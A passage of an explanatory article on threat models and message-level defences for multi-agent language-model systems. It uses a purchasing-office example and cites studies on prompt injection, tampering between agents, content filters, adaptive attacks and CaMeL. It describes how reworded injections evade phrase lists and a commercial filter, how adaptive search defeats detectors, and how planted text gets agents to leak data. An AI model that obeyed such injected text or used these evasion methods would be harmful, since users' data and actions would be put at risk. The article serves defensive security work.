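# Threat models for multi-agent AI systems: what defences on messages cover and what they leave out

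## What is a threat model, and who might attack a system of agents?

An agent is a program built around a large language model that works towards a goal by calling tools and exchanging messages. In a multi-agent AI system, agents divide up a task and pass the parts to one another as messages. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, describe an agent's operation as a loop. The model plans a step, the software around the model carries it out, and the outcome returns to the model as input for the next step. Two agents form a multi-agent system as soon as one can affect what the other does or knows, even if their only link is a file that both edit. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 rarely connected agents on purpose. The main exception was coding tools, in which one agent starts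 several workers and gives each a subtask.

Anyone who claims that a system of agents is secure has to say against whom, and a threat model states this. Rescorla and Korver (2003), in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, defined the term for people who draft internet standards. A threat model describes the capabilities an attacker is assumed to have: information, computing power, and any control over the system. Designers use it to identify the threats that concern them and to rule others explicitly out of scope. They need to exclude some threats because nearly every security system will fail against an attacker with enough dedication and resources, so a claim with no exclusions would almost always be false.

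A usable threat model also has to name what is being protected. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a layer of software that runs agents and controls their access to a computer. Its threat model lists the assets (such as files, credentials and the records needed to explain what happened), the components on which protection depends, and several things that the designers do not promise. For example, they do not promise that untrusted text will never change a model's plan, so a buyer worried about that would know to look for protection elsewhere.

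### A system of four agents

Suppose a company's purchasing office runs four agents. A coordinator takes requests from staff and divides up the work. A research agent reads the web, a database agent looks up company records, and a writing agent drafts documents and has a tool for sending email. Every message between them goes through a broker, a program that applies any checks the company has installed and then passes the message to the receiving agent. The research agent runs alone on machine 1 because it handles material from strangers. The other three agents and the broker share machine 2.

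A manager asks for an email comparing a supplier's current prices with what the company paid last year. The coordinator asks the research agent for the prices and the database agent for last year's invoices. The research agent finds the supplier's web page and replies with a summary. The coordinator combines the summary and the invoices into an instruction for the writing agent, which writes the comparison and sends it. An outsider's words on a public web page have therefore helped shape an instruction to an agent with access to email. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) describes a similar case, in which text from a web search affects a research agent's report, which then manipulates a trading agent that can place orders.

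The research agent's reply might say that the price is 40 euros a unit. This reply passes through several layers on its way to the coordinator. The top layer is its meaning, which matters because the coordinator's model will read the sentence and act on it. Below that is the message, a record with fields for sender, recipient and text, together with a digital signature that the research agent's software computes from the record and a secret key. The broker can use the matching public key to verify that someone who had the secret key signed exactly these characters, but this doesn't check whether 40 euros is the right price.

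The next layer is the network connection. Machine 1 cuts the message into packets and sends them to machine 2, normally under Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption that also protects web pages. Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* lists its aims as preventing eavesdropping, tampering and message forgery. This protection begins on machine 1 and ends on machine 2, where the broker receives the message in readable form. The operating system on each machine keeps programs apart and guards the file that holds the secret key. The lowest layer is the processor and memory, which hold the key and text while a program uses them. Each layer works only if the ones below it do. For example, a signature check is worthless if an attacker has altered the operating system so that every signature appears valid.

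Messages between the coordinator and the database agent don't cross the network, because both agents run on machine 2, so an attacker on the network can't intercept them. This arrangement is common. *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (2025) describes systems whose agents communicate by function calls, or by exchanges between processes, inside one computing environment.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that someone places where a model will read it, so that the model follows it as an instruction. It works because a language model has no firm line between instructions and data. Older software does. For example, a database can receive a command and a customer's name separately, so it treats the name as a name even if it looks like a command. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that a language model receives trusted instructions and untrusted material as a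 single stream of tokens (fragments of words) and processes them together. Developers can mark where the untrusted part begins and ends, but persistent attackers have kept finding ways round these markings.

Direct injection arrives through the input that users type, while indirect injection is placed in outside content that an agent fetches as it works, such as the supplier's web page. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested both on a six-agent system for analysing financial documents, and counted an attack as successful when an agent acted outside its permitted role. Indirect injection through tool output succeeded in 43% of attempts and direct injection in 19%. Each figure is the highest rate among three models from 2024, so it is closer to a worst case for older models than to an average for current ones.

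In a system with several agents, injected text can spread from one agent to another. If the research agent copies an instruction from the supplier's page into its summary, the coordinator will read that instruction as part of the research agent's work. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) describes how a message between agents can carry control as well as information, and recommends that the receiving agent treat it as a bounded contribution.

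### Four kinds of attacker

*From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025) sorts more than thirty attacks by technique, under headings such as input manipulation and protocol vulnerabilities. Rescorla and Korver prefer to sort attacks by the capabilities they require. This suits a threat model better because it specifies what the attacker has before the attack begins, which we call the starting capability. We distinguish four attackers by their starting capability.

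| Attacker | Starting capability | Place in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Content attacker | Can only place text where an agent will read it | Writes on a web page that the research agent visits |
| Peer attacker | Controls what one agent says and can send messages under its identity | Dictates the research agent's replies, which carry a valid signature |
| Network attacker | Can read, change, delay, drop or forge traffic between machines | Sits on the connection between machine 1 and machine 2 |
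| Machine attacker | Can run code, or read and change files, on a computer that runs an agent or a defence | Has a foothold on machine 1 or machine 2 |

Paul and Nandy consider a content attacker, who at the start controls material that at least one agent processes but none of the agents themselves. Their catalogue includes attacks in which a compromised agent misleads its neighbours, because an attacker who starts with only a document can, if the injection works, gain control over what an agent tells the others. Vetting every agent before admitting it to the system gives a company some protection against peer attackers, but doesn't address attacks that compromise an agent through the content it processes.

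There are several ways to begin as a peer attacker. Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, mention agents that come from untrusted third parties, a malicious organisation among several that run the system jointly, and a break-in through weaknesses in the computer or network behind an honest agent. In that last case a machine or network attacker has turned into a peer attacker, and a test that starts from the peer's position leaves the break-in itself unexamined. Wang and colleagues also let the attacker hold several agents and coordinate their answers. Their attacks reached success rates of up to 100% against the existing rules by which a manager agent combines the answers of a group. (The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that reach the attacker's goal in a test.)

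*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the clearest experiment on a network attacker. The attacker could read and change messages on their way to one victim agent, but had no access to other links, the agents themselves or their tools. It used a separate language model to study the intercepted messages and write replacements. Across two software frameworks and four ways of connecting the agents, the attack succeeded more than 40% of the time in every test and more than 70% of the time in most. The agents ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and their messages were neither encrypted nor signed.

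What a machine attacker gains depends on which machine they control. Controlling Machine 1 gives them the research agent and its secret key, while Machine 2 gives them the broker, along with the program that checks the messages.

Published threat models often cover only part of this range. *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on multi-agent systems, distinguishes three places to attack: the prompt, the agent and the environment. These roughly correspond to content and peer attackers, and leave out attacks on the wire and the computer. *TAMAS* also lets the attacker add a malicious tool to an agent's toolkit. This attacker is harder to classify, because the tool's author is a content attacker if the tool only feeds the agent misleading text, but a machine attacker from the outset if the tool's code runs on machine 2.

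### Why the four do not form a ladder

These attackers can't simply be ranked from weak to strong, because a defence against one may not stop another who has less access to the system. If TLS is working between machine 1 and machine 2, a network attacker can cut or slow the connection, so that the manager's email arrives late or not at all, but cannot change 40 euros to 14 without detection. Someone who can edit the supplier's page can still change the price before the research agent reads it, and can add an instruction as well. Without encryption and signatures, the network attacker can also rewrite whatever the research agent sends, as in the attack He and colleagues tested.

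A network attacker can still learn something from encrypted traffic. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, considered an eavesdropper who sees only the sizes and timing of encrypted packets while a language model streams its answer to a user. They sent 28 commercial models many versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, mixed with thousands of unrelated questions, and trained classifiers to pick out the topic. They projected that, with one such conversation among 10,000 others, the eavesdropper could find 5 to 20% of the target conversations for 17 of the models without any false alarms. The study used conversations between users and models, and the method may work better or worse on traffic between agents. In either case, the eavesdropper learns a topic but cannot use the method to insert text that the coordinator will read.

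Some attackers can be ranked by strength. An attacker with full control of machine 1 can use the research agent's key, and so can do everything a peer attacker in the research agent's place can do, as well as read the agent's messages before encryption. An attacker who can only read a few log files on machine 2 may achieve less than either. This kind of ranking is called a partial order, meaning that some pairs have a stronger and a weaker member while others can't be ranked.

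### What security rests on

Any claim about this system's security depends on certain components working correctly. These components are called the trusted computing base, and a failure in them can break the security of the whole system. "Trusted" means only that security depends on them, whether or not they are trustworthy.

Which components belong to the base depends on the claim. Suppose the company claims that the writing agent can send email only to staff, and the email tool enforces this with a fixed list of addresses. The base is then the tool's check, the list, and the operating system and hardware of machine 2. The claim would hold even if every language model followed an attacker's orders. Suppose instead the company claims that no injected instruction reaches the coordinator, because a language model in the broker reads each message and blocks suspicious ones. That model is then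 part of the base. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, has two classifiers of this kind in its base and lists them as a limitation. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that the same prompt can yield different outputs, so a base that contains a language model protects only with some probability, and nobody can prove that the model will always enforce the rules.

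Papers disagree about whether the agents' own models belong in the trusted base, the set of parts that a system's security depends on. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* leaves them out. It includes only the operating system, the mechanisms that isolate programs, the security policy, and a reference monitor, which permits or refuses each action according to that policy. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, includes the model's weights (the numbers it acquired in training) and its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), even though it also treats the model's output as untrusted. The two papers probably disagree less than they seem to, because the first recommends building systems that a misbehaving model cannot break, while the second lists the parts whose corruption would do damage. The trusted base can also include people. The *Agent libOS* threat model includes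 the human operator who approves an action, and an administrator with direct access to the database, since the administrator could alter the evidence.

### Out of scope, accepted, assumed or vulnerable

A threat is *out of scope* when a defence's designers make no claim about it. If the broker's developers put the theft of machine 2 out of scope, they have said nothing about how likely theft is or how much harm it would do.

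An *accepted risk* is a possible harm that someone has considered and decided to tolerate. The company may know that its content check (the program that reads each message and passes, changes or blocks it) misses some injected text, and decide that an occasional wrong price in an internal email is tolerable. Reid and colleagues write that an organisation may accept a higher failure rate where the potential harm is minor, and that the same failure can call for very different controls in another deployment. So the broker's developers can put a threat out of scope, but they cannot accept the risk on behalf of the companies that use the broker.

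An *assumption* is a condition that a security claim depends on but that the defence does not ensure. In the example, the signatures depend on the research agent's key staying secret. This assumption can fail without an attacker, for instance if a backup job copies the key into a shared folder.

A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker can use. If the broker accepts an old signed message a second time as if it were new, an attacker can repeat an order without forging anything, and the signature scheme has failed at something its designers meant it to do. Putting a threat out of scope does not repair the flaws that make it possible. If the broker's developers exclude machine attackers, a hole in machine 2's operating system is still there, and the company knows from the exclusion that somebody else has to close it. Rescorla and Korver likewise want authors to distinguish attacks that are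 out of scope from attacks that are in scope and still succeed.

### Two meanings of "message-level"

Engineers who build web services, programs that call one another over the web, have long used the term "message-level security" for signing and encrypting the message itself rather than the connection that carries it. Rescorla and Korver make the same distinction between object security and channel security, using email as their example. An encrypted connection protects an email in transit but leaves the text unprotected in the recipient's mailbox and on any server along the way. If the sender encrypts and signs the email itself, it stays protected until the recipient opens it, and the signature identifies the actual sender, not just the last machine that passed it on. In the four-agent system, the protection from TLS between the machines ends at the broker. A signature on the research agent's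 reply remains valid after the broker relays it, and the coordinator's software can check it again.

With language models, the phrase has a second sense, which includes reading the message's content. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts tampering in older distributed systems, which is a problem of protocol integrity, with injection between agents, which works on meaning and passes malicious instructions off as legitimate tasks. It attributes such injection to the usual lack of cryptographic authentication between agents. That is only part of the explanation, because an agent that has accepted an injected instruction will still sign its messages validly.

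"Message-level defence" here covers both senses, along with rules about which agents may send messages to which. A forged message containing an innocent sentence fails a signature check but passes a content check. If the research agent really sent the message but the sentence is an injected instruction, the signature is valid and only a content check might stop it.

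## What can defences on messages stop?

Companies can protect messages between agents with signatures and a record of origin, fixed message formats, content checks, labels that mark text as data, and rules on which agents may message each other. Some of these defences are exact, such as a signature check, which gives the same result every time and which nobody knows a practical way to pass without the key. Others depend on a model's interpretation of a sentence and become much less effective once an attacker studies them. The exact defences check only narrow properties, however, and none checks whether the receiving agent should carry out the request in a message.

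### Signatures and records of origin

The research agent's software signs a record *m*, which should contain the sender, recipient, text, task and a number that goes up by one with each message. The software computes *s* = Sign(*k*, *m*) with the agent's secret key *k*, and the broker computes Verify(*p*, *m*, *s*) with the matching public key *p*. If an attacker changes 40 to 14 or alters the recipient's name in transit, the check fails.

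On its own, this check doesn't stop a replay, in which an attacker captures a valid message, such as the approval of one purchase, and sends it again for the next purchase. The broker uses the message number and the task field to prevent this. It stores the highest number it has accepted from each sender and rejects any message whose number isn't higher. It also rejects an approval whose task doesn't match the current purchase. Alternatively, the receiver can include a new random number in its question and accept only a signed reply that repeats it. Message numbers depend on the broker's stored records, so a broker that loses them in a restart may accept old messages again. Message numbers also can't restore a deleted message, although a gap in the sequence shows that one is missing.

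A valid signature shows which key signed the record and that the record hasn't changed since. It is no evidence that the price is right or that the agent wasn't hijacked, because the agent's software signs whatever the model produces.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* by Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) is the classic treatment of signed lies. Several generals surround a city and must agree, by messenger, whether to attack or retreat, but some of them are traitors. With unsigned messages, three generals can't guarantee agreement if even one is a traitor. A lieutenant who hears "attack" from the commander, and hears from the other lieutenant that the commander said "retreat", can't tell which of the two is lying. If messages are signed, the other lieutenant can't invent an order from the commander, and a commander who signs two contradictory orders is exposed when the lieutenants compare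 them. The loyal generals can then reach the same decision however many traitors there are.

However, the loyal lieutenants are only guaranteed to agree with each other. If a treacherous commander sends everyone the same signed, disastrous order, they will all carry it out. The same holds in the purchasing office. If a hijacked research agent tells the coordinator that the price is 14 euros and the database agent that it is 40, the two can compare the signed messages and detect the discrepancy. But if it tells everyone 14, the signatures are valid and the messages match, so only a second source for the price would expose the error.

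A record of origin adds some history to the signature. In Paul and Nandy's proposed scheme, each message records the agent that produced it, the task it came from, and the agents that contributed earlier. Receiving agents set unsigned messages aside. Signing takes about 3 milliseconds per message, which is negligible next to a model call. With this record, the coordinator's software can tell that a sentence came from a public web page even after two agents have rewritten it. This only helps if the system acts on the information, for example by enforcing a rule that text from the web may not determine the recipient of an email.

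Signatures also help people investigate an attack afterwards. In *A2AS*, Neelou, Novikov and colleagues (2025) propose an industry framework that attaches a hash to each prompt. The hash is a short fingerprint computed from the content, origin and other details, and software rejects prompts whose hash doesn't match. They compare this to signing requests with a shared secret key. The key matters because anyone can compute a hash that doesn't use one. In their example, an injected instruction spreads between agents through a log file. The hashes are used to attribute requests and support the investigation, while other controls are used to stop the spread.

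### Fixed message formats

A fixed format specifies which fields a message may contain and what may go in each. The company could require the research agent to report a price as a product code, a number, a currency from a short list and a date. Ordinary program code in the broker can then reject anything else, including instructions written in sentences, without using a language model.

Checking the format of messages addresses an attack that Paul and Nandy tested, in which a tool's output gradually acquires extra fields that carry instructions. The attack worked in 38% of attempts on agents that didn't check the format. Capping the length of messages guards against very long replies, which can push the receiving agent's standing instructions out of the text that its model can take in at once.

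The attacker can still choose among the permitted values, for example by changing a price of 40 to 14, which has the same format. Paul and Nandy open with a case in which a tool's response tells a compliance agent to approve everything, the agent passes on an approval, and the orchestrator (their name for the coordinator) acts on it without checking again. Replacing the agent's message with a single yes-or-no field would remove all the injected text but would not prevent the harm, because the attacker only needed a "yes".

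Message formats also suit some jobs better than others. A summary of a supplier's delivery terms needs a free-text field, which can hold an instruction just as easily.

### Content checks

A content check has to judge the prose in a message. The simplest checks search for known attack phrases, while others use a trained classifier or a full language model. *ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) tested a phrase-based check at six points in a multi-agent system, including the user's request, tool output, text read from shared memory, and messages between agents.

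ChannelGuard starts from a fixed list *B* of 20 attack phrases. A small program turns each phrase, and each sentence of the incoming text *t*, into a vector (a list of numbers that represents its meaning). The check then computes

risk(*t*) = max cos(**e**(*s*), **e**(*b*)), over every sentence *s* in *t* and every phrase *b* in *B*.

Here **e** is the vector for a sentence, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. The score is the highest similarity between any sentence in the text and any attack phrase. Scoring sentences separately stops an attacker from lowering the score by placing one bad sentence in a long harmless passage. ChannelGuard blocks the text if the score is 0.60 or more. It keeps only the first two sentences if the score is between 0.42 and 0.60, and passes the text unchanged if the score is below 0.42.

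In one case, a tool returned a correct fact followed by an instruction to output a marker. The marker was a harmless string, and the attack counted as successful if that string appeared in the agent's final answer. The instruction scored 0.952 against one of the listed phrases, above the 0.60 threshold, so ChannelGuard blocked the tool's whole output and the agent had to answer without it. In another case, an attacker requested the same marker in different words. The request wasn't similar enough to any listed phrase to be blocked, it passed every other check, and the marker appeared in the answer.

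Hossain and colleagues also estimate how far a blocked sentence's vector would have to move to fall below the threshold. For a score of *c* the formula is (*c* − 0.60)/√(1 − *c*²), which gives 1.15 for the sentence above and 0.16 for a sentence in shared memory that scored 0.714. The formula is an approximation for small movements, and the exact values are about 0.58 and 0.15. Attackers choose words rather than vectors, though, and a change of wording can move a vector a long way while the request stays the same.

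The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded without and with ChannelGuard, with 30 attempts behind every figure.

| Attack | GPT-5 | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection in the user's request | 33% → 17% | 80% → 3% | 77% → 10% |
| The same, reworded to avoid the listed phrases | 67% → 67% | 63% → 60% | 57% → 57% |
| Injection in a tool's output | 0% → 0% | 7% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
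| Forged role labels in shared memory | 0% → 0% | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| One directive added to every worker's subtask | not tested | 7% → 0% | 7% → 7% |

The drop in direct injection on Qwen and Llama, two small models that the researchers ran on a laptop, is far too large to be chance. The other changes could be chance, because with 30 attempts a rate near 50% is uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way. The fall from 63% to 60% is a difference of one attempt. GPT-5 ran behind the content filter of its cloud provider, Microsoft Azure. The filter stopped 6 of the 30 plain injections and none of the reworded ones, so rewording got past a commercial filter as well as the phrase list.

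Almost all of the gain came from the check on the user's request. When Hossain and colleagues removed it, the success rate of direct injection went back up to 73% on Qwen and 77% on Llama. Removing any other check made no difference on those two models. They ran this comparison only for attacks that enter through the user's request, so it doesn't show that the other checks are useless. In the other tests, though, the check on subtasks going out to workers blocked few messages, and the two checks nearest the final answer blocked none. The check on the workers' output blocked more. When the attacker added a directive to every subtask, it blocked all 30 runs on Qwen and 11 on Llama, although only 2 of the 30 attacks had succeeded on either model without ChannelGuard.

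The results for tools need similar care. ChannelGuard blocked all 30 injections in tool output on each of five models, but without it, four of the models had already resisted or been shielded from all 30, and only 2 had got through on Qwen. The experiment is therefore much clearer evidence that ChannelGuard blocks these attacks than that it prevents harm. Hossain and colleagues call the existing protection "borrowed safety" because it can disappear when a company changes its model or provider, which is a fair reason for a company to want its own check.

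The test also favoured the phrase list, because three of the 20 phrases contain the exact marker that counted as success. One of these was the closest match in about half of all blocks on Qwen and Llama. When Hossain and colleagues reran some of the attacks with random markers, the check still caught 178 of 180 on those two models, so most of the effect seems to come from the wording around the marker. However, they left the three phrases in the list. The rule of keeping only the first two sentences also worked every time on tool output, where the injected text always came last in the test. In users' requests, where the injected text often came first, 59% of the shortened attacks on Llama still succeeded.

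Each check took about 5 milliseconds, accuracy on 30 mathematics problems didn't change, and false alarms were rare. Moving the threshold to reduce false alarms lets more attacks through, and vice versa. With the threshold at 0.70 instead of 0.60, direct injection succeeded about 30% of the time on the two small models.

Two other checks did better on the reworded attacks. A language model acting as a classifier stopped all of them on Qwen and Llama but missed 43% on GPT-5. SmoothLLM, which runs a model on several randomly altered copies of the input and takes a vote, cut the attacks' success rate to between 13% and 20%. But the researchers had reworded the attacks to get past ChannelGuard's list, so neither of the other checks was tested against attacks designed to evade it.

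### Marking text as data

A developer can label suspicious text instead of blocking it, and tell the model to treat it as information only. Spotlighting, the best-known method, marks or encodes untrusted text so its origin stands out. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's task after the untrusted text, so the model reads the task last. In *A2AS*, software wraps tool output and users' commands in separate tags, and a standing instruction tells the model to distrust the text inside them.

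Even if software applies the tags perfectly, the model may still follow the text between them. If the broker wrapped every reply from the research agent in a tag meaning "from the web", the coordinator's model would read that tag as more text. Neelou and colleagues acknowledge that models differ in how well they follow instructions about tags and that small models may be unable to do so reliably. They claim a significant reduction in successful attacks but report no measurements of their own.

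### When attackers adapt

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (users' own attempts to make a model break its rules). In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed an attack text, tried it on the defended model, scored the result, and used the score to improve the next attempt. Sometimes another language model wrote the new versions, and sometimes the researchers trained a model on the scores. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 human attackers.

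The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test for agents that use tools, had success rates as low as 1% against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching. Adaptive search raised the attack success rate to more than 95% against both defences. Many of the successful attacks left the user's task in place and presented the attacker's task as part of it, which explains why prompt sandwiching didn't help by repeating the user's task.

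Classifiers did little better. The search got past three of the four more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. The successful texts often looked like ordinary office procedure, so a classifier strict enough to catch them would also have blocked a lot of legitimate text. Two other defences relied on a secret, such as a hidden test question, that the attacker wasn't supposed to know about. One of these, MELON, let through 76% of attacks when the search used no information about it, and 95% when the attackers knew how it worked.

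These numbers may not fully apply to a broker between agents, because the search against the detectors received the detector's confidence score after every try, and someone who edits a supplier's web page gets no such feedback. The attack would be slower but still possible, since anyone can download a publicly available detector and rehearse against a private copy, and the human attackers succeeded in every scenario with limited feedback. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having as one layer, because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers.

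Other studies found similar results. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues broke all eight defences they tried, with success rates above 50%. Maloyan and Namiot's 2026 review of 78 studies, cited by Paul and Nandy, puts the success rate of adaptive attacks on leading defences above 85%. Most of this evidence comes from single agents, and it is not yet known how much harder a chain of several agents is to attack. The closest evidence here comes from ChannelGuard's reworded attacks, which needed no search.

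A low success rate for a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a content check or a label is secure, because it only measures how the defence performs against attackers who don't know about it.

### Rules on who may message whom

Four agents have 12 possible one-way routes between them. The purchasing office needs only six, because the coordinator exchanges messages with each of the other three agents, and those three have no reason to message each other. The broker can enforce this with a short list of allowed routes. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes the same kind of control in OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent framework whose gateway routes messages, verifies signatures and controls access.

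With such a list, a hijacked research agent can't send an order directly to the writing agent. Like a signature check, the list works however the attacker words the order. But it relies on the sender's name being genuine, so in practice it needs signatures or an equivalent.

An attacker can still use the routes that the list permits. The research agent may message the coordinator, and the coordinator may message the writing agent, so an instruction that the coordinator accepts and repeats will reach the writing agent. The rule adds a step for the attacker, who must now get the coordinator, which sees everything, to accept the instruction too.

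Paul and Nandy also monitor the traffic on permitted routes. Their detector looks for unexpected recipients, unusual volumes, odd content and messages out of the normal order. They report that it caught 84% of attempts to use one compromised agent to make the whole system fail through the orchestrator. Most of these measures would not detect an attack that keeps to the normal pattern of traffic, such as one wrong price in an ordinary reply.

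### Do the defences add up?

Each mechanism leaves something out, so it makes sense to combine them. Paul and Nandy tested a combination on their six-agent system, using 14 types of attack with 50 attack texts each. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, by where the attack entered. Each rate is again the highest among three models from 2024.

| Defence | User input | Tool output | Messages between agents | Orchestrator |
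|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the system prompt only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signatures and record of origin | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Format and content checks | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Limits on each agent's tools | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitoring of traffic | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four together | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

They summarise this as a fall from 31.2% to 4.2% overall. Weighting the top row by the number of attack types in each category (three through user input, four through tool output, four through messages and three through the orchestrator) also gives 31.2%, but the same calculation on the bottom row gives 3.2%. The difference is small and the stated figure makes the defence look worse, so this may be a slip.

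The result for signatures is a bigger problem. Paul and Nandy say that signing prevents poisoned replies because injected instructions can't forge a valid signature. But they define a poisoned reply as one in which a compromised agent puts instructions in its own output, and that agent's software will sign the output as usual, so the attacker doesn't need to forge anything. Signing would stop these attacks only if the researchers inserted the text into the channel from outside, without the sender's key, and in that case they tested defence against a network attacker rather than a hijacked agent.

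The numbers don't fit the explanation either. Paul and Nandy credit signing with preventing three of the four attacks on messages. The fourth, which floods the receiver with long replies, succeeded 28% of the time. If signing had reduced the other three to zero and left the fourth unchanged, the average would be 7%, but the table gives 2.8%. The format and content checks run at every agent's boundary and include a length cap meant to stop the fourth attack, yet they left the success rate of attacks on messages between agents at exactly 31%. Also, four attack types with 50 texts each make 200 attempts, so each success adds half a percentage point. One run of each text therefore can't produce a rate of 1.2%, though repeated runs might.

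The paper's publication status doesn't settle these doubts. A footer places it in the proceedings of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, and the conference's website lists it. It is unclear from either whether the main conference or one of its workshops accepted the paper, which is short for a main-conference paper. Workshops usually review papers more lightly.

The general pattern still holds, whatever the exact numbers. Signatures did nothing against injection through user input or tool output, as expected, because the agent that reads the bad text is genuine. Paul and Nandy also kept their attack texts fixed during testing and say that adaptive attackers might do better, so 4.2% (or 3.2%) shouldn't be read as a forecast.

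In the row for tool limits, each agent could use only the tools its role required, and rules outside the model enforced this. No agent managed to use a forbidden tool, but injection through tool output still succeeded 34% of the time. An attacker can still misuse permitted tools, such as the email tool the writing agent needs for its job.

### Limiting what untrusted text can trigger

CaMeL, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), assumes that malicious text will reach a model and limits what that text can make the agent do. It splits an agent into two models. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), a planning model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, but never the outside data. It writes a short program that fixes which tools the agent will call and in what order. A second, quarantined model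 reads the outside data and has no tools.

Suppose a single CaMeL agent did the whole purchasing task. Its program would fetch the supplier's page, have the quarantined model extract the price, look up the invoices, have the quarantined model write the comparison, and email it to the manager. If the page contains an instruction to send the invoices to an outsider, the quarantined model may well try to follow it. But the program has no step that emails an outsider, and the quarantined model can't add one.

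This property, called control-flow integrity, means that the agent's tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Data can still select between branches already in the plan, such as "if the price is above 50 euros, ask the manager first". Data can also end up inside a tool call. If the plan takes an email address from the supplier's page, the attacker chooses the recipient without changing the plan. CaMeL therefore also labels every value with its origin and who may read it, and checks a policy before each call. A policy might forbid sending invoices to an address that came from the web.

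None of this depends on recognising an attack, so rewording doesn't help the attacker as it does against a content check. None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke used this kind of design, so their results aren't evidence for or against it.

#### Why the guarantee fails between agents

CaMeL protects one agent whose user is trustworthy, but in a system of agents, the writing agent's "user" is the coordinator. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents on GPT-5.2: a coordinator, an agent that reads a database, and an agent that sends notifications. They asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants over Slack, a workplace chat service, and planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

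The database agent and the orchestrator both kept to their plans, and neither planning model saw the planted text. The orchestrator's program then inserted the summary, including the planted text, into a sentence asking the notification agent to send it. The notification agent's planning model treated the whole sentence as its user's request and wrote a program with an extra step that emailed the applicants' data to the outsider. The system leaked the data even though each agent had followed the rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to the next.

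They also argue that this is close to unavoidable because, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any hierarchy of two or more such agents with at least one untrusted data source will lack control-flow integrity as a system. Protecting agents individually still blocks some attacks. In a different setup, where the attacker needed the database agent itself to make an extra query, all five attempts failed.

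Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request from one agent to another into separate channels for instructions and data, and the data carries labels of its origin. The receiving agent's planning model sees only the instructions. In the purchasing office, the writing agent's planner would read "compare the two attached values and email the result to the manager", and only its quarantined model would read the values. This combines a fixed message format with a record of origin, and software outside the models enforces the distinction between instructions and data, which tags rely on the model to respect.

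On multi-agent tasks developed from AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The drop from 0.2% to 0.0% is tiny, so the case for multi-CaMeL rests much more on the worked attack and the argument behind it than on this average. The agents also completed fewer legitimate tasks under multi-CaMeL, although the loss was modest for the strongest models.

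#### What these designs leave uncovered

Peters-Gill and colleagues limit their claims to hierarchies, in which every agent except the top one takes orders from exactly one other. They also ran their experiments without data policies because, they argued, any particular choice would have been arbitrary. The results therefore cover which tools the agents call, but not the inputs they give those tools. If the supplier's page gives a false price of 14 euros, the plan still runs as intended and the manager receives a comparison based on that price.

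Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, list further gaps in the original design. They work for a security company, report no attacks on CaMeL itself, and cite the wrong paper for it in their bibliography, so their arguments are more useful than their figures. They point out that CaMeL trusts the user's first request, so it fails if someone tricks an employee into pasting an attacker's text into that request. CaMeL also doesn't inspect the agent's final output, so a summary can repeat an instruction from a document, and a reader may carry it out.

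Tallam and Miller warn that a program can leak information through the way it runs, even when it obeys every policy. Suppose a plan fetches a public web page once for each unpaid invoice. Each fetch is harmless and sends no confidential data, but whoever runs the website can count the visits and learn how many invoices are unpaid. Errors and delays that depend on confidential values leak information in the same way. Tallam and Miller suggest capping or batching repeated calls. They also warn that somebody has to write and maintain a policy for every tool, and that people who get too many approval requests start clicking yes without reading them.

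## Which attacks never pass through a checked message?

A check in the broker can stop only the attacks that pass through the broker. The general principle is complete mediation, one of eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* by Saltzer and Schroeder (1975). It requires a system to check every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. They add that the system needs a reliable way to identify who made each request. They also warn against saving time by reusing an earlier check's result, because permissions may have changed since.

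Reusing an old result is an easy mistake with agents. Suppose the broker passes the research agent's summary to the coordinator, which saves it in a shared folder. A week later, the writing agent, which can send email, opens the summary. The broker approved delivery only to the coordinator, so nobody has checked whether the writing agent should read it.

The table lists what can influence an agent in the purchasing office, assuming the company has put its checks only in the broker.

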